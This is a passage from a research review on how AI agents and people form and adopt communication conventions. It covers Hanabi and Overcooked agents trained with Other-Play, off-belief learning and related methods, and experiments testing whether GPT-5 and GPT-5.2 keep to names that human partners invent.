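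The last term is meant to prevent this through mixed-play, as Sarkar and colleagues call it. A game begins with moves drawn at random from self-play and cross-play, then switches to ordinary self-play at an unannounced moment, and only the moves after the switch count. An agent that gives up after a failed handshake now loses points. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a small game in which two players move along a beam. When an agent using the old convention played one using the new convention, a player stepped off the beam in 16% of games with β at 0 and in none with β at 0.5. With β at 1, the new agent repeated the old convention in 24% of games.

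For the test with people, Sarkar and colleagues trained a single agent to play well with itself and to imitate every convention in the set. In the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, 25 people scored an average of 3.68 with this agent, 2.48 with a version trained without mixed-play and 2.08 with a plain self-play agent. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25, and the difference between that and the agent's 3.68 was barely statistically significant.

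Sarkar and colleagues also found that 20 of these 25 people mostly followed the convention that self-play had found first, three mostly followed another, and two mostly followed a third. Nobody kept to a single convention throughout. The self-play agent had learned the most popular convention and still had the lowest score, so much of CoMeDi's advantage probably came from coping with people's departures from that convention.

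The agent chose its moves from the current state of the kitchen, although one participant wrote that it "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future". Sarkar and colleagues leave building an agent that learns from its history with a user to future work. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a partner's position and direction reveal much about the convention in use. A Hanabi hint reveals much less, because it looks the same under both readings.

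A finite population of training partners will always miss some human strategies. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a model that learns from records of people or simulated agents and generates new partners. The model represents each partner's style as a point in a space. Choosing new points produces new partners, including blends of the recorded ones, and a cooperating agent trains with a new partner in every game. With a small amount of human data, designers can also concentrate on the part of the space where people's styles lie. In Overcooked, agents trained this way scored higher with human partners than agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or CoMeDi, even when the model had learned from the same simulated populations. Contrary to earlier published results, Liang and colleagues also found that training on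 human data worked very well, especially in a more complex kitchen.

All these agents can handle a new convention if it resembles those in training or if they can see the right response from the situation. An agent with memory can do somewhat better. Mirsky and colleagues describe MeLIBA, which trains an agent to choose some of its actions to learn about its partner. This is still a kind of type inference, but the agent learns the types and how to tell them apart instead of receiving them from a designer. Such training probably won't prepare an agent for a convention unlike any it has encountered. Other-Play and off-belief learning instead train agents to avoid arbitrary conventions.

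### Separating the task from the partner

An agent that meets a new code should not have to learn the whole game again. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built the distinction between task skills and partner skills into a neural network. One part of the network, the task module, is the same for every partner. It takes the state of the game *s* and produces a probability for each action, *g*(*a* | *s*), along with a set of numbers *z* that summarize the state. Each partner also has a module, which takes *z* and produces its own probabilities, *hᵢ*(*a* | *z*). With partner *i*, the agent chooses actions in proportion to the product

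*g*(*a* | *s*) × *hᵢ*(*a* | *z*).

For example, suppose two players score a point if they both pull the same good lever. If levers 2 and 4 are good, the task module might give each a probability of 0.5 and the rest almost nothing. The module for a partner who favours lever 2 might give it 0.9 and lever 4 0.1. After combining and rescaling these probabilities, the agent pulls lever 2 with a probability of about 0.9. The task module rules out the bad levers, and the partner module settles the arbitrary choice between the good ones.

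The network's structure doesn't force the modules to divide the work like this, so Shih and colleagues encourage it with a training penalty that grows with the gap between the task module's probabilities and the average of the agent's strategies across all its training partners. That average puts nearly all its weight on one action when every partner calls for it, but spreads over the reasonable options when partners differ, so that the partner modules determine which one the agent picks. To adapt to someone new, the agent keeps the trained task module, adds a blank partner module and continues to train both.

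The same design should let an agent carry a partner's convention into a new task, if people carry theirs over too. Shih and colleagues tested this with 23 pairs of people who played the lever game without talking. Each pair had five tries at three versions of the game, two of which had two good levers, and then moved on to three new versions. On their first attempt, pairs did much better in a new version with the same two good levers as before than in one with a different pair of good levers, seemingly because they kept the choice they had already made.

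Shih and colleagues tested the agents on a larger lever game, the block-copying game in which only one player sees the pattern, and a small version of Hanabi with a single colour. They compared their network with one that used the same strategy for every partner, one that had partner modules but no penalty, and a standard method for learning to adapt quickly. Their network generally adapted best to new partners. In the lever and block games, it also did better than the version without the penalty when familiar partners moved to a changed task. The partners were programs, although in one lever game they imitated the choices of the people in the study.

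Unlike type inference, this design doesn't need the partner's convention to be on a list, because a blank module can in principle learn any response to *z*. But it needs repeated practice with the new partner and a score to learn from, and a person may not have the patience for many failed attempts. The task module can also slow learning at first, because it gives a very low probability to any action that no training partner called for, and further training has to raise it.

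A deeper limitation is that Shih and colleagues assume an agent can learn nothing from a partner's choice in one state about that partner's choices in other states. That suits arbitrary choices between levers, but it would prevent the AI from using the woman's blue hint on slot one to interpret a red hint on slot three. Human partners expect conventions to extend further, as Ji and colleagues found when conventions for some tangrams carried over to similar ones.

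### Beliefs about one partner and about everyone

Hawkins and colleagues designed their hierarchical model, CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference), to explain how people form conventions, but it also describes what an agent could infer from each exchange. It replaces the list of types with all the ways of assigning meanings to a set of words. With two words and two objects, there are four such assignments, or lexicons. The agent assigns a probability to each lexicon its partner might be using and updates these probabilities after every exchange.

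A speaker in the model wants to be understood but also to be brief. To refer to an object *o*, the speaker gives each possible utterance *u* the score

(1 − *w*) log L(*o* | *u*) − *w* *c*(*u*),

where L(*o* | *u*) is the probability that a listener who takes the words literally will choose *o*, *c*(*u*) is the number of words, and *w* is the weight on brevity. Since the speaker does not know the listener's lexicon, the score is an average over all the possible ones, weighted by their probabilities.

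In one simulation, the speaker wants the listener to choose a square rather than a circle. Each of two words has a 0.55 chance of meaning the square to this listener and a 0.45 chance of meaning the circle. One word alone misleads the listener with probability 0.45, while the two together mislead the listener only if both mean the circle, which has a probability of about 0.2. If the two words contradict each other, the listener guesses. The table shows the average scores using the simulation's weight of 0.24 and the added assumption that a misled listener still has a 1% chance of choosing correctly.

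| Chance that each word means the square | Score for one word | Score for both words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.81 | −1.45 |
| 0.95 | −0.41 | −0.54 |

At first, the longer description is the better choice. Each success makes the speaker more confident of both words, and by the time the chance reaches 0.95, one word is better. In 1,000 simulated pairs, the average description fell from about 1.5 words to about one, a small version of the shortening in the tangram experiments. Hawkins and colleagues argue that this shortening is hard to reconcile with simpler rules that just repeat whatever worked, because under those rules, success with a long description should make the speaker more likely to use it again.

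Agents in the model also learn from what their partner doesn't say. If a partner uses one word for the square, the other word probably means something else. The same reasoning can show how widely a new word applies. Hawkins and colleagues had pairs of people refer to coloured and patterned shapes with made-up words such as "niwa". Pairs that often had to tell a light blue square from a dark blue one almost always ended up with a separate word for each shape. Pairs that never had to make such distinctions reported an average of 2.3 words that each covered two similar shapes, compared with 0.04 for the other group. An AI partner that hears a new name should therefore consider which alternatives were in view, since they are good evidence of how specific the name is.

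Hawkins and colleagues compare CHAI, which represents beliefs about both individual partners and the community, with two simpler schemes. In complete pooling, the agent treats all its experience as evidence about one shared language and ignores who said what. In no pooling, it keeps a separate record for each partner and starts from scratch with each new one. CHAI uses partial pooling, in which the agent treats each partner's lexicon as a variation on a community pattern, and evidence about one partner changes its beliefs about that pattern only a little.

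To take made-up numbers, suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the neighbour hint is common in its community, and that 80% of players use the hint if it is common but only 5% do if it is not. After the woman has given the hint many times, the AI is sure that she uses it, but she is still only one player. The chance that the next stranger uses it rises from about 6% to 15%, and ten more hints from her would not change that figure. If a second player also uses the hint, the figure rises to 59%, and a third brings it to 78%.

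The AI should therefore follow the code with the woman, keep it in its record of her, and read a stranger's hints in the standard way. It should begin to expect the code from others only when several people have used it independently. An agent that pooled data from all its partners would treat her thirtieth hint as further evidence about everybody, and would soon misread other people's ordinary hints.

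Hawkins and colleagues tested partial pooling with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played a reference game by text chat with each of the other three in turn, always with the same four tangrams. As partial pooling predicts, people's descriptions got shorter as they played with one partner and longer again when the partner changed, but their opening descriptions were shorter with each new partner. Members of a group also increasingly used the same words, even when they weren't currently playing together.

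The complete-pooling model does not predict the longer descriptions after a change of partner, and the no-pooling model fails to predict the shorter openings or the spread of words. In simulations, complete pooling also made agents keep using their first partner's terms, and agreement within pairs fell from 99% to 85% at the first change. The human pairs showed no such fall. Practice at describing tangrams could explain the shorter openings, but it less easily explains why a group would settle on the same words.

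CHAI can handle a convention the agent has never met, as long as it is a new combination of words and meanings the agent already has. For the neighbour hint, the agent would have to include "the card next to this one" among the meanings it considers. The main obstacle is the number of combinations. There are almost nine trillion ways to give each of 12 words one of 12 tangrams as its meaning, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that exact calculation is infeasible for anything close to ordinary language.

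### Systems that learned from their users

In 2016, Sida Wang, Percy Liang and Christopher Manning built a game in which the computer starts with no knowledge of language. The player types an instruction for rearranging coloured blocks, using any words, including invented ones. The computer offers a ranked list of possible results, the player picks the right one, and the computer adjusts its links between words and operations. Among the 100 people who played, those who used words consistently and avoided synonyms tended to do better. With the more strategic players, the computer learned faster if it also assumed that different phrases probably had different meanings, much as the agents in CHAI do.

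The game worked because it had only a small set of operations, so the computer had to learn which words went with which operation but never had to discover a new operation. In a 2017 follow-up, Wang and others let users define new phrases in terms of simpler commands, so people could build complex instructions from a small core language and share them with other users.

A 2020 system by Hawkins, Minae Kwon and others applied partner-specific learning to neural networks that describe images in ordinary English. Hawkins and colleagues later explained that the system replaces CHAI's impossible calculation with a fixed number of small training steps. The network's initial weights represent the community's language, and the adjusted weights represent the current partner's. A penalty on large changes keeps the network from losing its general English while it learns one person's terms.

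Large language models have since made retraining unnecessary in many such cases. A user can define a term in the conversation, and the model can use it in its next message. Researchers have also begun to use post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training, to teach models to shorten their descriptions and keep to agreed terms as people do.

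## How well do game-playing agents read signals that go beyond the rules?

A single game of Hanabi gives an agent little evidence from which to learn its partner's code. Many researchers have therefore tried to train Hanabi agents that don't need to learn one. These agents avoid arbitrary codes and rely on signals that a stranger could work out. This helps when the stranger reasons the same way, but it leaves the agents poorly prepared for a person who invents a signal partway through the game.

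### How self-play produces private codes

Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) uses a card game to illustrate the problem. Alice draws a red or blue card, and Bob, who can't see it, has to guess the colour. Both win $5 if he is right. Before he guesses, Alice can send him the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card.

Nothing in the rules connects the numbers with the colours. Suppose that early in training, Alice happens to send 1 slightly more often when the card is blue. Bob then does a little better by guessing blue after a 1, and once he does, Alice does better by sending 1 for every blue card. They end up with a perfect code that earns $5 a game, compared with $4 for showing the card. Another training run may begin with the opposite accident and end with the opposite code. Agents from different runs therefore have matching codes only half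 the time and average $2.50.

Codes can also build on one another. In an example from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), two players already treat a hinted card as playable, so a player who leaves such a card in hand can signal that something else is more urgent. Self-play agents can build up many such layers, and each agent expects its partner to follow all of them. People usually reason only a few steps deep about each other, and fewer if they think the other person is inexperienced.

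### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues introduced the problem of zero-shot coordination and proposed a remedy called Other-Play, in which an agent trains with a partner that uses a relabelled version of the agent's own strategy. In Hanabi, each player gets a private renaming of the five colours at the start of every training game, drawn at random from the 120 possible ones, so one player's blue may be the other's green. Ordinary self-play looks for the strategy π that maximises J(π, π), while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all the renamings φ.

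A code such as "blue means play your first card" stops working under Other-Play training, because the colour the partner sees changes from game to game. In the ten-lever game, relabelling makes the nine equal levers interchangeable, so the agent learns to pull the tenth. Hu and colleagues prove that if the designer of one player uses Other-Play, the designer of the other can do no better than to use it too.

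In groups of 12 Hanabi agents that differed in network design and random starting point, the method raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable, it raised the average from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed at about 24 throughout.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points from games in which the team lost all its lives. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but both agents played the same 20 decks, and the Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 of them. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents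 that differed from it only in their random starting point, so this kind of cross-play score was a poor guide to play with people.

Other-Play removes only codes that depend on the labels it shuffles. One agent trained this way used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called. The woman's neighbour hint also still works after any renaming, so Other-Play wouldn't stop two agents from developing her code in training. It also wouldn't help an agent that had developed a different code understand her.

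Designers also have to tell Other-Play which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play to symmetries that an algorithm learns, including some that go beyond relabelling.

An Other-Play agent trains only with relabelled copies of itself, so its training includes no partners whose signals follow a different principle. Its strategy also stays fixed during the game.

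### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning suppresses private codes by changing how an agent interprets its partner. During training, the agent assumes that its partner's past actions all came from a fixed strategy, π₀, and that both players will use the strategy it is learning, π₁, from here on. At the first level, π₀ chooses actions at random. If a random player gives the hint "blue", the agent can still conclude that the card is blue, because the rules guarantee it, but it learns nothing from the player's choice of that hint over another.

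In the card game with the two colours, Bob now treats 1 and 2 as noise. Alice's code earns nothing, and she learns to pay the $1. In general, the agent values its situation τ, meaning everything it has seen and done so far, as

V(τ) = Σ*ₛ* B₀(*s* | τ) V₁(*s*).

Here B₀(*s* | τ) is the probability of the hidden state *s* if π₀ had chosen all the past actions, and V₁(*s*) is the expected score from that state if both players use π₁ from then on.

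The agent's different assumptions about the past and the future matter, as Hu and colleagues show with a game in which Alice knows whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can signal with a light without losing points, lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob's guess adds 10 points if it is right and subtracts 10 if it is wrong. Ten self-play agents all used the light, and in cross-play they scored 10 or −10 depending on whether their codes matched. Agents trained to respond to a fully random partner took the 1, since informing a partner who guesses at random doesn't help. The off-belief agents removed the barrier and scored 5 with one another.

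Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀, off-belief learning has exactly one solution, so separate training runs should reach the same strategy. The proof requires players to take turns. If two players choose at the same time and only need to match, the method reduces to self-play and can settle on either option. Designers can avoid this by imposing an order on the moves, but the order may change the strategy.

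A strictly literal player misses a lot of information, so designers can repeat the procedure with the level-1 strategy as the new π₀. A level-2 agent expects its partner to give useful hints and make sensible moves. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner can see something wrong with it. Each higher level builds on the one below it in the same way. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, where a team that loses its third life scores zero.

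| Agent | With a copy | With separately trained agents of its own type | With an agent that signals plays by number | With an agent that signals plays by colour | With a human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
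| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agents scored almost 21 points without any conventions. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. The Other-Play agents had learned to signal plays with numbers, which the colour shuffling doesn't change, and they did very badly with a partner that used colours instead. They scored high with a partner that used numbers, but that partner was itself an Other-Play agent, so the score is less impressive than it looks.

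From level 2 to level 4, scores rose by about 3 points with the colour-signalling partner and fell by 1.5 with the number-signalling one. Agents at deeper levels seem to commit more firmly to one way of reading hints, which helps only with partners that share it. Scores with the human proxy, a program trained to copy games from an online platform, rose with every level, but only slightly after level 2.

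Like off-belief learning, k-level reasoning builds up levels of reasoning, with each level learning the best response to the level below. Hu and colleagues tried this for the Other-Play paper and got cross-play scores of at most about 2.5. Cui and colleagues later got competitive results with strangers, including a human-like program, by training all the levels at the same time.

When the woman hints "blue" to mean the card next to the blue one, a level-1 agent learns only that its first card is blue and the others are not. It will probably keep the card until it gets more information, so the team loses a hint token but no life. It will treat her tenth such hint the same way as the first. A higher-level agent, which has learned that a colour hint marks a playable card, will probably play the blue 4. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and conclude that agents will need "fundamentally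 new methods" to adapt to their partners and introduce conventions during a game, as people do.

### Surprising moves that a partner can work out

People can understand some improvised signals without any shared history. A caller once rang the emergency number in Oregon and asked for a pizza. The dispatcher said it was the wrong number, but the caller insisted that the dispatcher wasn't understanding. The dispatcher then realized that the caller couldn't speak freely, asked whether "the other guy" was still there, and sent police with instructions to turn off their sirens. The dispatcher could infer the hidden meaning because the request made no sense as an ordinary call.

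In *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022), Hu, Sokota and colleagues introduced an algorithm named IMPROVISED. They assume that the players share a blueprint, a usual way of playing that everyone knows. A self-explaining deviation consists of an action by one player that is very unlikely under the blueprint and a response by another player. The two actions together must have a higher expected score than ordinary play, and the second player must be able to work out the response using only the first action and what everyone knows.

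Their toy problem puts Alice on a balcony and Bob on the ground beside a lever. The lever releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Alice can see which, but Bob cannot. If she jumps and no trampoline appears, she dies, and if he releases the tiger, it eats him. Under a cautious blueprint, she stays put and he leaves the lever alone. Neither can do better by changing alone, so a method that considers only one player's change at a time cannot improve on this blueprint. But if Alice jumps, Bob can infer that the lever releases the trampoline, because she would never jump if it released the tiger, so he should pull it.

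IMPROVISED finds this solution by considering both changes together. For each surprising action *a*₁ and response *a*₂, it computes

max[*q*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂), *q*(*s*)]

and averages the result over every situation *s* that Alice might be in, as far as Bob can tell. The first term is the expected score after the two actions, and the second is the expected score under the blueprint. The maximum is there because Alice will deviate only when it helps. Both players can do this calculation separately, since it uses only what they both know. Bob answers a surprising action with the response that has the best average. Alice can predict his answer, so she checks whether it would help in the situation she actually sees.

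In the balcony game, a trampoline is present one time in ten and a successful escape is worth 1, so jumping and pulling the lever earns 0.1 on average. IMPROVISED found this solution every time. One standard learning method found it in only 2 of 20 runs, and another found it in none of 24.

If two responses to the same action look equally good, IMPROVISED has Alice assume that Bob might choose either, and she gives up the signal if that makes it too risky. This would rule out the neighbour hint, because nothing both players know favours the card next to the hinted one over the rest of the hand.

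The finesse is a much better candidate, because the hint would be a blunder unless the next player held the missing card. Hu and colleagues tested 1,000 positions from three-player Hanabi in which a finesse would work. Their blueprint, an agent trained to imitate people, performed no finesses in these positions on its own. A search method that changes only one player's action performed 52, and two versions of IMPROVISED performed 264 and 269. When one version could deviate from the blueprint at any point in 100 full games, the average score rose from 17.80 to 23.54. It performed 29 finesses in those games, far fewer than expert players would.

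These results come from teams in which every player ran IMPROVISED and knew the others' blueprint exactly. Neither condition holds with a human partner. An AI with a wrong idea of how its partner usually plays could mistake an ordinary hint for a signal, or overlook a real one. A finesse also needs a third player who responds correctly. When Hu and colleagues forced the first two players to make the right moves, the agent trained on human games completed the finesse 86% of the time, while three agents trained without human data did so 32% to 43% of the time.

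### The convention gap

A team's score does not show how much its players get from a hint beyond its literal content. Fukushima and colleagues measure this by comparing how often cards fail with how often they should fail if hints meant only what they literally state. For each card played, they compute the probability *p̂* that it will not fit on its stack, given all the hints so far and every card the player can see. If *y* is 1 when the card fails and 0 when it succeeds, then over *N* plays

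convention gap = (1/*N*) Σ *p̂ᵢ* − (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*.

For example, suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its number is from 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The player can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand or among the discards. That leaves eight possibilities: two blue 4s and one each of the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5. Three of the eight would fit, so the probability of success is 3/8, or 37.5%, and the probability of failure is 5/8. If players succeed with such cards more than 37.5% of the time, the gap is positive.

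Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

1. the shuffle is fair;
2. the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results, such as which cards a hint points to;
3. the player uses nothing except the record of the game.

A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or number would meet the second condition. In simulations that met all three conditions, the gap over about two million plays was −0.01 percentage points. So if the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices conveyed more than the colour or number named.

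The table gives the main results. Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Humans with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Humans with the AI "Full" | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Humans with the AI "Intentional" | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
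| Humans with the AI "Outer" | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Pairs of rule-based AIs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief pairs, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief pairs, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Human pairs failed less often than they would have by playing safe. On each turn, Fukushima and colleagues identified the card in the player's hand with the lowest literal risk. These cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the cards people chose.

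The figure for pairs of rule-based AIs is weak evidence about AI in general because the agents were simple programs. Four of the seven played only cards that were certain to fit, so their gap was exactly zero whatever their partners tried to convey. The gap rose as off-belief agents were trained to interpret more, from +12.4 at level 2 to +16.9 at level 3 and +19.9 at level 4. Agents at these levels chose cards that were riskier by the literal measure, but fewer of those cards failed than at level 1.

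### What people read into an AI's hints

The games between people and AIs come from a 2017 experiment with three rule-based agents. Outer points out playable cards but names their colour or number at random. If there is no playable card to point out, it gives whatever new information it can. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as instructions to play or discard a card.

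Judged by what the hints literally said, people took similar risks with all three agents, but their cards failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The cards that Outer's hints pointed to were playable 44% of the time, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. When people played a card right after a hint, it failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with each of the other two. This is probably because people took a hint as a request to play the card, which is the usual convention, and Outer did not hint that way. The experiment assigned agents at random for each game, and the difference also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared games that the same people played with different agents. Two of the 228 participants made more than half of the human plays, but leaving them out changed the results little.

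Full's results show the benefits and risks of an AI acting on a person's hints. The cards it played were predicted to fail 32% of the time but failed only 15% of the time, so the hints helped it considerably. Intentional played almost only cards it was certain would succeed. Teams with Full lost their third life in 61% of games, compared with 26% for teams with Intentional. Counting those games as zero, Full's teams averaged 7.2 points and Intentional's 12.1. In the remaining games, Full's teams scored higher, 18.5 to 16.4, although this compares only the games that went well enough to finish. An AI that reads more into hints can play more cards, but in a game with only three lives it also needs to judge well when it might be wrong.

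A positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention. In one simulation, a player who played the newest card in the latest hint had a gap of +15.5 points, because its partner tended to hint playable cards. A person could learn the same habit by watching an AI for a few games. The gap also depends on which cards people choose to play, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean better cooperation.

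### Pointing to one card and meaning another

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, broke the gap down by situation to find out which signals people and off-belief agents share. About three quarters of the level-5 agents' gap comes from plays made right after a colour hint on the same card, where a simple rule applies: the hint marks the card as playable. These were 40% of the agents' plays. By the literal measure, 41% of these cards should have failed, but fewer than 1% did. People had almost the same gap in this situation, +40.9 points compared with the agents' +40.3. In the situations where people and agents behaved alike, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

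The rule leads to more mistakes with a partner who doesn't use it. When level-5 agents played with level-1 agents, 13.3% of the cards the level-5 agents played right after a colour hint failed, compared with 0.8% when they played with a copy of themselves. These pairs averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that a level-1 agent scored with a copy of itself. Levels 2 to 5 played well together, probably because each level keeps most of the conventions of the one below.

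People and agents differed most when a hint pointed to one card and the player then played another. Among human plays, 2.6% came right after a colour hint on a different card, with a gap of +61.3 points. For level-5 agents, the share was 0.3% and the gap was +13.7 points. In the 193 clearest human cases, no hint had ever pointed to the card played. Based on a literal reading of the hints, 69.6% of these plays were predicted to fail, but only 5.7% did. No level of off-belief agent learned to use hints in this way.

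The woman's neighbour hint belongs to this category. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce such signals because each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it. Level-1 agents give hints to convey their literal meaning, so a level-2 agent has little reason to connect a hint on one card with a different card, and higher levels inherit this limitation. The explanation is plausible but untested. Adding levels would not obviously help, since the people in these games did not appear to play like higher-level agents.

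A large gap also doesn't show how much a team depends on a particular convention. Fukushima and Puphal barred pairs of level-5 agents from playing a card right after a colour hint on it. The average score fell only from 24.10 to 22.07, because the agents played many of the same cards a turn later. When eight types of play were blocked one at a time, the drops in score added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84. The agents could apparently make up for the loss of one signal as long as others remained. Fukushima and Puphal could not run this test on hints that point to a different card, because the agents used such hints too rarely.

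Training agents to imitate people may not teach them to read these signals either. Fukushima and Puphal trained an agent to copy 1,700 human games and then paired it with a level-5 agent. It learned the common colour-hint rule, but its gap after a colour hint on a different card was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. The signal is rare, so the agent had few examples to learn from. Its partner may also have contributed, because level-5 agents seldom hint in this way and a person might have misread such a partner too. Agents trained on far more human games might do better.

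The human pairs came from hanab.live, where players learn shared conventions, so they did not have to invent such signals. These conventions include finesses, in which a player gives a hint about one card to tell the partner to play another from an agreed position. A second collection of 1,858 games from the same site showed nearly the same pattern, which supports the result for that community but not for Hanabi players in general. Pairs who appeared together in only one game in the first collection had a gap of +23.6 points, compared with +26.6 for pairs with five or more games together. The difference should have been larger if partners had built up much of their understanding with each other, so most of what these players read into a hint seems to have come from standard conventions they already knew.

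## Do language models adopt the terms a human partner invents?

A large language model's input includes the conversation so far, so if a person calls a figure "the ice skater" in the first round, the phrase is still in the input in the fifth. Language models also readily repeat their users' words. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in logs of real conversations with ChatGPT from when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The score for a noun is the chance that a reply contains it when the previous message did, minus the chance that any reply contains it. Across 100 common English nouns, most of which had a synonym, the average was 0.44 for the model and 0.14 for its users. People talking to each other scored between 0.10 and 0.13.

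A model can repeat a common noun its partner used without understanding anything about the partner. Adopting a term the partner invented is harder, because the model has to work out what the term refers to and then use it itself, perhaps many turns later. Three experiments from 2026 tested this with the repeated reference game, and the models did much worse than their tendency to repeat a partner's words would suggest.

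### Naming tangrams with GPT-5

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had 109 students play with either another student or OpenAI's GPT-5, without telling them which. Each pair saw a grid of 10 tangrams and played 50 rounds, in five blocks, with each figure as the target once per block. The partners swapped the roles of director and matcher after each round. After every guess, both saw the target and the figure the matcher had picked. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the students, plus notes on format, and ran at a low reasoning setting. Copies of GPT-5 also played with each other.

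| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

The human pairs shortened their descriptions, as people usually do, from 20 words to 6. The GPT-5 pairs overtook them in accuracy but barely shortened their descriptions, which averaged 58 words at the start. The mixed pairs began about as accurate as the GPT-5 pairs but ended far less accurate than either of the other groups.

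Jones and colleagues also measured how much of their earlier wording pairs reused for each figure. They divided the number of words two successive descriptions shared by the number of distinct words across the two. If "ice skater" follows "ice skater with one leg out", for example, the score is 2/6, or 0.33. By the last block, human pairs scored 0.43, mixed pairs 0.3 and GPT-5 pairs about twice as much as human pairs. The score falls when a pair drops words, even if it adds no new ones. A GPT-5 pair that repeats the same 56 words gets a high score without ever settling on a name. The mixed pairs' low score is more informative, because they shortened their descriptions less than human pairs did and still reused less of their wording.

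In the transcripts, people often proposed a short name for a figure and GPT-5 didn't adopt it. But the score covers both partners, so some of the shortfall may come from people who didn't reuse GPT-5's wording, since they had little reason to memorize a long list of triangles and angles.

### GPT-5.2 as director and as matcher

Because Jones and colleagues' players alternated roles, their accuracy figures combine skill at describing with skill at understanding. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, kept each player in one role. The director saw 12 pictures of baskets in a certain order and described them so that the matcher could arrange the same baskets in that order. The matcher had four extra baskets, so that the last choices would not be too easy. The partners could exchange unlimited typed messages and repeated the task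 four times with the same baskets in new orders. The AI was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, which let it reply about as quickly as a person.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | below 80% | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |

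When GPT-5.2 directed a person, the pair started out slightly more accurate than human pairs, but their accuracy then fell about 15 points a round, to roughly 40% by the fourth. Zeng and colleagues found two causes. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. It also kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Only the second is a failure to keep to a convention, so the fall in accuracy overstates how badly GPT-5.2 handled names. How much of its wording it reused is better evidence. In the second round, GPT-5.2 reused as much of its earlier descriptions as human directors did, a little over half, but it reused much less in the third and fourth. This kind of change slowed listeners in Metzing and Brennan's experiment with the "shiny cylinder".

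When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other group and stayed about the same. The directors shortened their descriptions from round to round, but these pairs still exchanged more words and messages than any others, partly because GPT-5.2 often asked for confirmation. It also tended to confirm a placement by repeating the whole description, where a human matcher would type "got it". In one conversation, it kept using terms from earlier rounds while the director tried out new ones.

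Human matchers sometimes helped create a name. In one human pair, the matcher supplied part of "scary rodent", which both partners then used for a basket. Some people who had GPT-5.2 as their director began by asking it questions, then seemed to decide this was pointless and stopped. They rated how much the collaboration had improved at 2.12 out of 5 on average.

### Whether two copies of a model form conventions

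Jones and colleagues conclude that copies of GPT-5 form conventions with each other. Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of building common ground, even with a copy of itself. In their study, the scores of AI pairs fell from 92% to 77% over four rounds.

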